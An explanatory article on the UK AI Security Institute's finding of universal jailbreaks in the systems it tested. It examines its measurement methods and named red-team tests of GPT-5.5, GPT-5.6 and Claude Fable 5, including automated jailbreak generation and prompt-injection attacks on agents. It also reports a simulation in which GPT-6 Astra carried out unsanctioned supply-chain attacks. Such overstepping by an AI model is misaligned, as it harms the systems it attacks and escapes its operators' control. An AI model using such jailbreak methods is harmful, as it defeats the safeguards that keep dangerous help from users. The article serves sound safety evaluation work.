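# The UK AI Security Institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in every AI system it has tested

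## The institute and its claim about AI safeguards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the British government. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangers to national security and public safety. As part of this work, it attacks safeguards, the measures AI companies use to try to stop users getting harmful help from a model. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, each time with a method that worked across a range of harmful requests. It had made a similar statement in May 2024, and its chief technology officer made another in April 2026. The three statements make different claims, though they are easy to confuse.

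### A tester without a regulator's powers

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, in a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. In early 2024 it had two dozen researchers. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, far more than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

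AISI began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The web page for its two directors' letter of 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), still lists it there. That may be out of date, because an October speech by the AI minister, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), came out under the name of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

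AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model or to keep one off the market. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it described itself as "not a regulator" but "a secondary check", left release decisions to the companies, and said it did not aim to certify any system as safe. Companies give AISI access by agreement, often before a model goes on sale, and in September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star. But the companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their top models, and they can stop cooperating. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the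 White House asked the leading companies in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models again.

In return, AISI's red team, which simulates attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do, shares its results with the companies. Each developer then tries to fix the problem and reports back.

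### The layers of protection

Developers use safeguards because the same ability can help a student or a poisoner. In one of AISI's own studies, people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Much of such a protocol is ordinary biology, so a company that removed the whole subject from its model would lose legitimate users as well as dangerous ones. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which contains the universal-jailbreak finding, AISI noted early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can work, though it was unsure how precisely it works. Companies mostly leave the knowledge in and try to control the model's output.

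Refusal training is a safeguard inside the model. After a model has learned from its main body of text, the developer trains it further to turn down requests for illegal or dangerous help. This learned tendency is stored in the same parameters as the model's other abilities, and a request made in an unusual way may fall outside what the training covered.

Many companies therefore add classifiers around the model. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. AISI's example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. If refusal training fails to prevent a harmful answer, a classifier can block it before the user sees it. But developers may build a classifier to detect only content about biological weapons, for example, which leaves refusal training as the only safeguard against requests about other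 crimes.

Developers also monitor accounts over a longer timescale and ban users who appear malicious, so even someone who has found a jailbreak may lose the ability to use it. Some companies also run bounty programmes to learn which attacks are spreading on the internet, and then defend against them.

An attacker who wants a steady supply of answers from a well-defended system has to get past all of these safeguards together. Most of them are ineffective for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The user can remove the refusal training with little effort and switch off any classifier, and the developer cannot fix copies on other people's machines.

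AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, even on closed systems, but argues that they give governments and others time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen fast, so a dangerous ability that exists only in a few guarded systems today will be cheap and widespread later. Strong safeguards on the leading systems lengthen the interval before that happens, which is sometimes called an "adaptation buffer".

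### One answer or nearly all of them

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. AISI uses "universal jailbreak" to mean a single jailbreak that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model.

An invented example shows the difference between an ordinary jailbreak and a universal one. A project has ten steps, each of which is a harmful request that a model ought to refuse. The model refuses all ten when asked plainly. One attacker finds a wording that gets the model to answer request four, but no adaptation of it works on the other nine. This is a jailbreak, and it raises the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, from zero to 10%. A second attacker finds a procedure that works for nine of the ten requests with only the question changed. This is a universal jailbreak in the sense used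 here, even though request seven still fails. AISI refers to "a range" of requests and "a high rate" of compliance, but sets no exact threshold.

A narrow jailbreak is enough to get an embarrassing screenshot but is of little use for a project with many steps. The attacker would have to find a new jailbreak for each remaining step, and every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to spot the account and close it. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker does the hard work once. They can then ask follow-up questions, describe what went wrong and ask again, as people do when they use a model for anything complicated. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, makes this central to his definition. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he says a universal jailbreak lets users carry out "harmful processes that require many model interactions", and he contrasts it with getting a model to say something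 toxic once.

The answers also have to be right. If each of the nine answers in the example independently has a 50% chance of being correct, the chance that all nine are correct is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. At 90% it is 39%, and at 99% it is 91%. Real errors are not independent, and an expert would catch some of them, but a novice often could not, and the model's help makes the most difference to novices. So a jailbreak that made the model comply but give less accurate answers would be much less dangerous than its compliance rate suggested. AISI reported in December 2025 that its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

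AISI's main report defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of requests to a given model, so the same attack need not work on every model or for every kind of harm. AISI is inconsistent about the kinds of harm covered. In a blog post of 18 December 2025, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it describes universal jailbreaks as overriding safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories". Yet the main report gives the time AISI's experts needed to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse alone, and separate times for other categories on the same model. The main report's definition fits those tests better. A universal jailbreak may therefore work for many questions about biological weapons, but that would not show whether the same method works for, say, cyberattacks.

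### Three statements that sound alike

AISI reported weak safeguards before it had tested many models. In February 2024 it described an exercise with the company Faculty AI in which basic prompting immediately broke a language model's safeguards. AISI first made a statement about a whole group of models on 20 May 2024, when it wrote in a technical blog post that "all tested LLMs remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots). Its *fourth progress report*, published the same day, contained almost the same phrase.

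The universal-jailbreak finding came nineteen months later. Then in April 2026 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer at the time, spoke of vulnerabilities in every system. She left that post in September to become the institute's vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records.

| Date | Statement | What must hold for each system tested |
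|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks" | Simple attacks work well |
| December 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for every system tested | One attack, easy or hard to find, works across a range of requests |
| April 2026 | Leung: vulnerabilities in every system | There is some gap, wide or narrow |

The May 2024 statement is about how little effort AISI needed to get past the models' safeguards. It used one attack for each model, and it considered these attacks relatively basic. They also worked on questions that AISI had set aside while designing them, so they had some of the breadth of a universal jailbreak, though AISI did not yet use that term. AISI was testing only how well refusal training held up, and it left other layers of protection for later work.

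By December 2025 AISI had dropped the word "basic" from its general claim, with good reason. One of the systems had taken its experts more than seven hours and a newly invented attack to jailbreak. Such a system fits the December statement but would make the May 2024 one false, so quoting the two as a single unchanging result misses an improvement that AISI itself reported. The later statement is stronger in another respect, because it explicitly requires jailbreaks to work broadly and comes with the claim about accuracy.

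Leung's remark is the weakest of the three claims because it mentions only vulnerabilities, and a universal jailbreak is just one kind of vulnerability. AISI found, for instance, that safeguards could be patchy within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Such a gap would count as a vulnerability. The remark would still be true if AISI had stopped finding universal jailbreaks by the spring of 2026, so it is not evidence that the December finding held for the models released in between. In the executive summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI also wrote only of vulnerabilities in every system, and kept the stronger claim for the chapter on safeguards. Press coverage can be even less precise. The Star reported that AISI had found "major safety gaps in every leading AI model they have tested", which could mean any of the three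 claims.

All three statements concern systems that AISI chose to test. In 2024 AISI said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was likely to be. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025, though AISI warns that it may leave out recent ones. The jailbreak finding probably covers a different number of systems, because AISI did not apply every method in every area of its research. The report's chapter on safeguards gives no separate count of the systems AISI attacked.

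A sample chosen in this way cannot show what percentage of all AI systems have universal jailbreaks. But there is little reason to expect the untested systems to be more secure. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money that developers spend on them, and its sample includes systems from companies that have spent heavily. A small developer with no classifiers or red team is unlikely to have stronger safeguards, though AISI's tests do not show that its safeguards are weaker.

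Each result also applies to the version of the system that AISI tested, with the safeguards switched on at the time. AISI then helps the developer fix the vulnerability, so a jailbreak that counts towards "every system we've tested" may no longer work on the version the public uses.

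## Results pooled across unnamed models, 2024 and 2025

AISI based its May 2024 and December 2025 statements on different measurements. In 2024 it counted how many harmful questions the models answered. In 2025 it mostly reported how long its experts took to jailbreak each model. It left the models unnamed both times, and explained in 2025 that it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers.

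### The April 2024 test

AISI ran the earlier test in April 2024 on five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The safeguard results cover only the first four, and AISI gave no reason for leaving Yellow out, so the published evidence for its phrase "all tested LLMs" comes from four models.

The harmful questions came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set that AISI wrote itself, made up of requests for information that hardly anyone would need for a legitimate purpose. The choice of questions matters because a model that answers a harmless question has not failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked through the 160 "harmful" prompts of another jailbreak study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

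AISI asked each model its questions plainly and then again with an attack. Both conditions are necessary because, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out, two systems can refuse plain requests equally often but differ greatly in how easily an attacker gets past them.

For the attack condition, AISI tuned one simple attack per model on a small number of questions, then scored it on others it had held back. Without the held-back questions, AISI could not have told whether an attack worked broadly or was only fitted to the questions used for tuning.

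A language model judged whether each answer complied with the request, and human experts also graded answers. AISI recorded compliance for both the tested model's first answer and the most compliant of five answers to the same question under the same attack.

A model that complies with a harmful request can still give a wrong answer. AISI could not check this directly, because neither set of harmful questions had correct answers that it could report scores against. It instead asked the models a separate, private set of benign questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and found that correctness did not fall substantially. This is decent but indirect evidence that the attacks left the models' abilities intact, because a model could answer the benign questions correctly under attack and still give vague or mistaken answers to the harmful ones.

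Without an attack, most of the models complied with relatively few harmful requests, though Green's compliance rate on the private set reached 28%. With an attack, all four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question in both sets. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put these compliance rates at 90% to 100%.

### What five tries do to the result

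Counting an attack as successful if it works "at least once in five tries" gives a higher success rate than counting each try separately. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. At *p* = 50%, this is 97%. At *p* = 37%, it is still 90%, the bottom of Infosecurity Magazine's range, so an attack that fails on most tries could still produce AISI's headline result.

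That calculation gives every question the same chance of being answered, which is unrealistic. If a model under attack always answered half of the questions and never answered the other half, its score would be 50% after five tries or any other number. AISI's result therefore shows that, under attack, none of the four models reliably refused a large share of the questions.

The number of tries matters most when someone compares two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second got only one answer per question. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, without a jailbreak. It complied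 at least once in 50 tries on 83% of them. The study that the prompts came from had reported 31%, using a single try and a somewhat different grader.

Comparing Green's 28% with "almost every question" requires the same care. A model with a 28% chance of answering each harmful question on a single try would answer 81% of them at least once in five tries, without any attack. The real figure would probably be lower, since models tend to refuse some questions every time. But a fair estimate of the attack's effect still requires the same number of tries with and without it.

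Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader mistakes 5% of refusals for compliance, a model that refuses five times in a row has a 23% chance of being recorded as compliant. AISI's human graders would have caught some of these errors, but AISI published no error rate for this part of the test.

None of this makes the 2024 safeguards look much stronger. A real attacker can easily make five attempts, just as AISI can, and refusal training alone does nothing to stop them. Repeated attempts become harder only when the developer also monitors accounts and bans people who keep probing.

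The more lasting problem with the 2024 measure was that every model's compliance rate was close to 100%, so the results could not show which of two models was harder to break or whether the next year's models were any better. To make those comparisons, AISI needed to measure how much effort an attack took.

### The December 2025 results

For the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI improved on the indirect check of 2024 by directly comparing jailbroken models' answers to forbidden requests with those of a model without safeguards. It claimed that the answers were close, but published no accuracy scores to support this and did not say how many requests it used. AISI sensibly withheld details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, but without them readers cannot judge how close the answers were.

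AISI does not say how many of the 30-plus systems it attacked, even in the appendix that sets out the limits of the data. The number matters because "every system" is a stronger finding if it means 30 systems than if it means five. If AISI had drawn its systems at random from a larger group and broken them all, 30 successes would show with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of the group could withstand the same team, while five successes would show only that at most about 45% could. AISI did not choose its systems at random, so neither figure applies directly.

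According to the appendix, AISI sometimes tested a version of a model with different safeguards from the public version. AISI does not state how often this happened in the safeguard tests, or whether the public version's safeguards were stronger or weaker.

The figures AISI did publish are four pairs of expert attack times, which measure how long its specialists needed to find a working universal jailbreak.

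| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that came out six months apart | 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) | About 40 |
| Two recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| An open-weight and a closed model | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) | 15 |

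The first two comparisons concern biological misuse, which AISI calls one of the most heavily defended areas. The four comparisons cover at most seven systems, and perhaps fewer, because AISI does not say whether the five-hour model is the same one each time.

Davies had already given most of these times in his talk, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI posted on 1 December 2025. He called the change from ten minutes to seven hours "real progress", and said he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier. He also used the gaps between kinds of request to explain why the public hears contradictory things about jailbreaks. A company's system card, which reports a model's safety tests, can make the model look very robust, and soon afterwards people on Twitter post toxic output from it. Both can be accurate, because the company's strongest defences cover a narrow set of requests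 and the people on Twitter are asking about something else.

AISI says biological misuse is also easier to defend against than some other kinds of misuse because requests for help with it have few harmless uses, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many legitimate customers. AISI thinks the gap between companies also reflects which systems each company has chosen to give its best defences.

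### How much the attack times can bear

The fortyfold increase in the safeguards chapter is based on two models and one team of experts. AISI does not report repeating either search with different people, so readers can't tell how much the times would vary.

A simple calculation shows roughly how well luck could explain the gaps. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak in the next minute never changes, like the chance of rolling a six. Two equally well-defended models would still take different times to break. The chance that the newer one takes at least *r* times as long as the older one is 1/(1 + *r*), which is 2.4% for a ratio of 40, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the fortyfold gap. Luck could more easily explain the tenfold gap between two companies, because there is an 18% chance that one of two equal models would take at least ten times as long as the other. AISI also chose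 which pairs to print, presumably because they were good illustrations.

A bigger difficulty is that the ratio compares finding and using a known attack with inventing a new one. The experts broke the older model using a vulnerability that was already public, so the ten minutes leave out the time its discoverer spent. For the newer model, AISI's team had to invent a sophisticated attack. That difference matters to attackers, who can use public attacks too. But a developer could raise a model's time above ten minutes just by blocking publicly known attacks, which is a smaller achievement than a factor of 40 suggests. And once someone invents and shares an attack on the seven-hour model, it takes only ten minutes to break until the developer fixes the problem.

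The attack on the older model succeeded on 98% of requests, and the attack on the newer model succeeded on 89%. AISI's description of them as similarly successful is fair, but reaching 98% on the newer model would presumably have taken longer than seven hours.

The team's skill also changes. Davies said that each time defenders had made progress over the previous two years, he and his colleagues had come up with more sophisticated attacks. The team could therefore do more in seven hours in late 2025 than in early 2024, so the attack times probably understate how much the best defences have improved against an attacker whose skill stayed the same. The times are also a poor guide to how beginners would fare. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, which is surely right, but it published no test of this. Davies called attack time a "pretty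 rough metric" and said that AISI was working on better ones.

AISI used two standards for success. For the fortyfold comparison it measured compliance, which it warns may not indicate risk because it does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. For the other three pairs it used a stricter standard and stopped timing only when the extracted information was nearly as accurate as an unsafeguarded model's. The five-hour and seven-hour results are therefore based on different standards and should not be used to rank those models.

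Other testers use different criteria for success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes red-teaming in which Anthropic gave attackers eight harmful questions and counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unsafeguarded model's answer. The attackers reported their own working time. Hours measured under these rules are not directly comparable with AISI's.

FAR.AI tried to make its results less dependent on one team's skill by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four named models with the same automated set of attacks under identical conditions, and assumed the attacker would use the same tools. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. For Grok 4.5, the cost was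 $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

This is a fairer comparison between models than AISI's, because every model faces the same attacker, but that attacker is not very inventive. FAR.AI built its attacks by recombining popular techniques, whereas AISI's seven-hour model was jailbroken only by a new one. A model with a high price on the leaderboard may therefore still have a universal jailbreak that a skilled person could find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit and calls its results a floor.

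### Whether smarter models are harder to break

AISI attributes the rise in attack times to work on defences. A rival explanation was that safeguards would improve as models became more capable in general. Davies recalled that when he entered the field, people thought smarter models might understand what an attacker was trying to do and refuse.

AISI tested the idea with data from a public competition held in March and April 2025. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted the competition, and AISI sponsored it with several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) to break the rules of their job. The competition used 22 models and 44 invented scenarios. In one, the attacker had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell insulin at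 ten times the legal maximum price. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4%, and attackers repeatedly got every model to produce every kind of target behaviour.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one try per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most models broke their rules in close to 100% of scenarios. Repeated tries had the same effect in AISI's 2024 results.

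AISI plotted the models' resistance to attacks from the competition against their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The fit was poor (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31), with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies acknowledged that more capable models tended to be more robust, as the optimists had hoped, but he contrasted this weak relationship with the fortyfold gain he credits to targeted investment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of comparable capability, differed substantially in robustness.

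The correlation of 0.31 is imprecise because it comes from only 19 models. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, which is consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The competition also tested something different from AISI's universal jailbreaks. Participants often planted instructions in material that an agent would read, and they were trying to make it leak records or misuse tools, not to extract a long series of answers about biological weapons. A classifier built to catch biological content would therefore not have helped the insulin seller.

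AISI's own attack times are a better argument for its view. Its experts needed ten minutes to break a model for one kind of request and five hours to break the same model for another, so general capability cannot explain the thirtyfold difference. Some of the gap may arise because biological requests are easier to tell apart from harmless ones, but that helps only a developer who has built defences that use the distinction.

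## Tests of named models, 2025 and 2026

AISI's pooled results do not show whose safeguards lasted ten minutes and whose lasted seven hours. Results for named systems come mostly from developers' blog posts and system cards. OpenAI reported AISI's test of GPT-5.5, for example, but AISI's own list of red-team posts has no entry for it. Companies have an interest in describing their repairs more fully than their failures, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unflattering results about their own systems.

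| System | AISI's access | Requests | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | Prototypes, models with fewer guardrails, the monitors' reasoning | Biological | No figure | Universal jailbreaks |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025, with AISI's American counterpart) | Prototypes, unprotected models, classifier scores | No breakdown | No figure | Universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | A version before the final safeguards | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
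| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Several rounds before launch | Cyber | Hours, in some cases | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Final launch safeguards | Cyber | A few hours, then about two days | Single questions, then parts of agent tasks |

### ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and AISI probed it again.

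AISI had much more access than a real attacker would. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so AISI could test others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

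AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Its testers used manual and automated attacks to find a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems. They also found configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the configuration, corrected how it enforced some policies and trained its classifiers further. It also used AISI's jailbreaks to measure how much the monitors had improved.

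OpenAI gave no attack times and did not separate the results for the two products. It reported that, in AISI's view, the full moderation system became substantially stronger. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the whole system, and it triggered many moderation flags in the process. An ordinary user who did that would probably have been banned before finishing. AISI showed that universal jailbreaks existed, but not that an outsider could have developed one undetected. An attacker with many accounts would presumably have had a better chance.

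OpenAI's post also describes an attack that could have let an outsider take control of a ChatGPT Agent session and impersonate its user on other websites. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the attack, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability within one business day. CAISI's test concerned security against hijacking, so its result is not evidence for or against AISI's finding on jailbreaks.

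Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, covers tests of the Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave both government teams early versions of the classifiers, models with protection ranging from none to full, and documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. The teams could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, which an ordinary user cannot.

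The teams found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The teams also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences when it published the post. Anthropic credits these discoveries to "government red-teamers" without separating AISI's from CAISI's, and gives no times.

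In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The 2026 tests of named models concerned cyberattacks. Developers find it harder to decide what to block in this area because a request to find flaws in software may come from its owner or from an attacker. OpenAI gives some advanced help only to users whose identity it has verified, and its safeguards have to stop everyone else from getting it.

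For GPT-5.5, OpenAI combined refusal training with two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model examined them and blocked high-risk answers. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against these safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied. It also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model uses tools over many steps. This makes the result more serious, because a jailbroken agent can carry out parts of an attack rather than just explain them.

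OpenAI did not publish the number of queries, so "every" is as hard to assess here as in AISI's "every system". OpenAI also did not report whether the answers were correct. Six hours is close to the longer time in AISI's 40-fold comparison, but that comparison concerned biological misuse, so the similar times do not show that defences had stayed the same.

OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards after AISI's test. AISI could not verify whether the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault. The system card therefore shows that AISI broke an earlier version of the safeguards, but not whether the same attack would have worked on the version that went on sale.

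OpenAI also ran separate red-teaming campaigns with outside experts, and the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns. OpenAI already knew about these attacks, so the result shows that the repairs worked against them but gives little indication of what a skilled team could find with another six hours.

AISI's results for GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, suggest that such a team would often find a jailbreak. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The jailbroken model also appeared to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking ability, which is evidence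 of accuracy that is missing for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also ran its own automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company gave the model new classifiers that check its internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

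These repairs may partly explain why FAR.AI's less inventive automated attacks found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the model's three versions.

### Claude Fable 5 and the bounty hunters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, with extra safeguards for public release. For cyber requests, a probe monitors the model's internal activity and sends suspicious conversations to a classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

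Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version of these safeguards to test as it wished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reproduces AISI's interim findings. Within a few hours, AISI's red team had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, the team had extended it to agent tasks, where it "sometimes enabled multiple steps" of malicious tool use. AISI could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks, but it was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic described no specific fix in the card and said it would keep improving the safeguards and working with AISI.

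The card also reports a public bounty for jailbreaks, run with Gray Swan. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts produced jailbreaks for individual tasks.

These results do not conflict, mainly because the bounty required more than AISI had achieved. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Its test tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities and creating ransomware, and the model had to complete them, in some cases over extended interactions. AISI's first jailbreak would have given a participant answers to single questions but no completed task. After two more days, AISI's attack still worked only on parts of long tasks, which falls short of Anthropic's definition.

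Participants in the bounty's public competition also had a different target, Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards but a different probe. A private competition did use Fable 5, but it received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after being blocked. AISI combined manual and automated attacks with testing by cybersecurity experts.

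A thousand hours of bounty hunting also differs from a thousand hours of work by one expert team. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably quick variations. And people working separately have to discover many of the same things for themselves.

AISI's jailbreak may have been universal by the institute's own, looser definition. It worked on single questions in more than one area of cyberattack, which resembles "a range of malicious requests". But AISI called it only "a jailbreak" and gave no compliance rate, so there isn't enough evidence to count it as universal.

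Shortly after a US order took Fable 5 offline, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that testers including AISI had found no universal jailbreak. That is consistent with the interim findings under Anthropic's definition, but the article did not mention that AISI had got past the safeguards for single questions within hours, or that its testing was unfinished.

Other tests in the card also suggest that single questions got past the safeguards more easily than whole tasks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about five days trying to apply AISI's February technique to Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Another approach, which took five days to adapt from an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, got the model to exploit a vulnerability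 in the Firefox browser.

An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. AISI succeeded within hours on the same kind of request, which shows that testing a model with public jailbreaks reveals little about its resistance to new ones.

Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". They lasted only hours when tested on single questions. In the harder test, which used complete agent tasks, they had not been broken after more than two days, so the outcome was still unknown at release.

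AISI warned against comparing models on these results, so they do not establish that Fable 5 was better protected than GPT-5.5, whose safeguards failed on agent tasks within six hours. AISI had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks during a short testing period, so some of the time spent on Fable 5 went into developing the test.

AISI also tested Mythos 5, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The safeguards were off, so the test measured the model's hacking ability and does not count as a jailbreak.

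### GPT-6 Astra and later Claude models

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests by four private organisations but no safeguard test by UK AISI. On 28 September, UK AISI published a different test of Astra, which found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. That test examined what the model does without permission, so it does not show whether a user could get past its safeguards.

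The private testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria of unlocking prohibited behaviour while preserving the model's ability to do the work. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations for them. OpenAI accepts that any deep learning model is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

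Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the outer safeguards switched off for both. This is evidence that Astra's refusal training improved, though the gap probably overstates the improvement because OpenAI created the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the model had not just learned to recognise that system's attacks.

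Anthropic used Fable 5's safeguards for Claude Opus 5, with one change. Its summary of cyber evaluations includes AISI testing, but that testing measured the model's ability to attack simulated networks, so it is not evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

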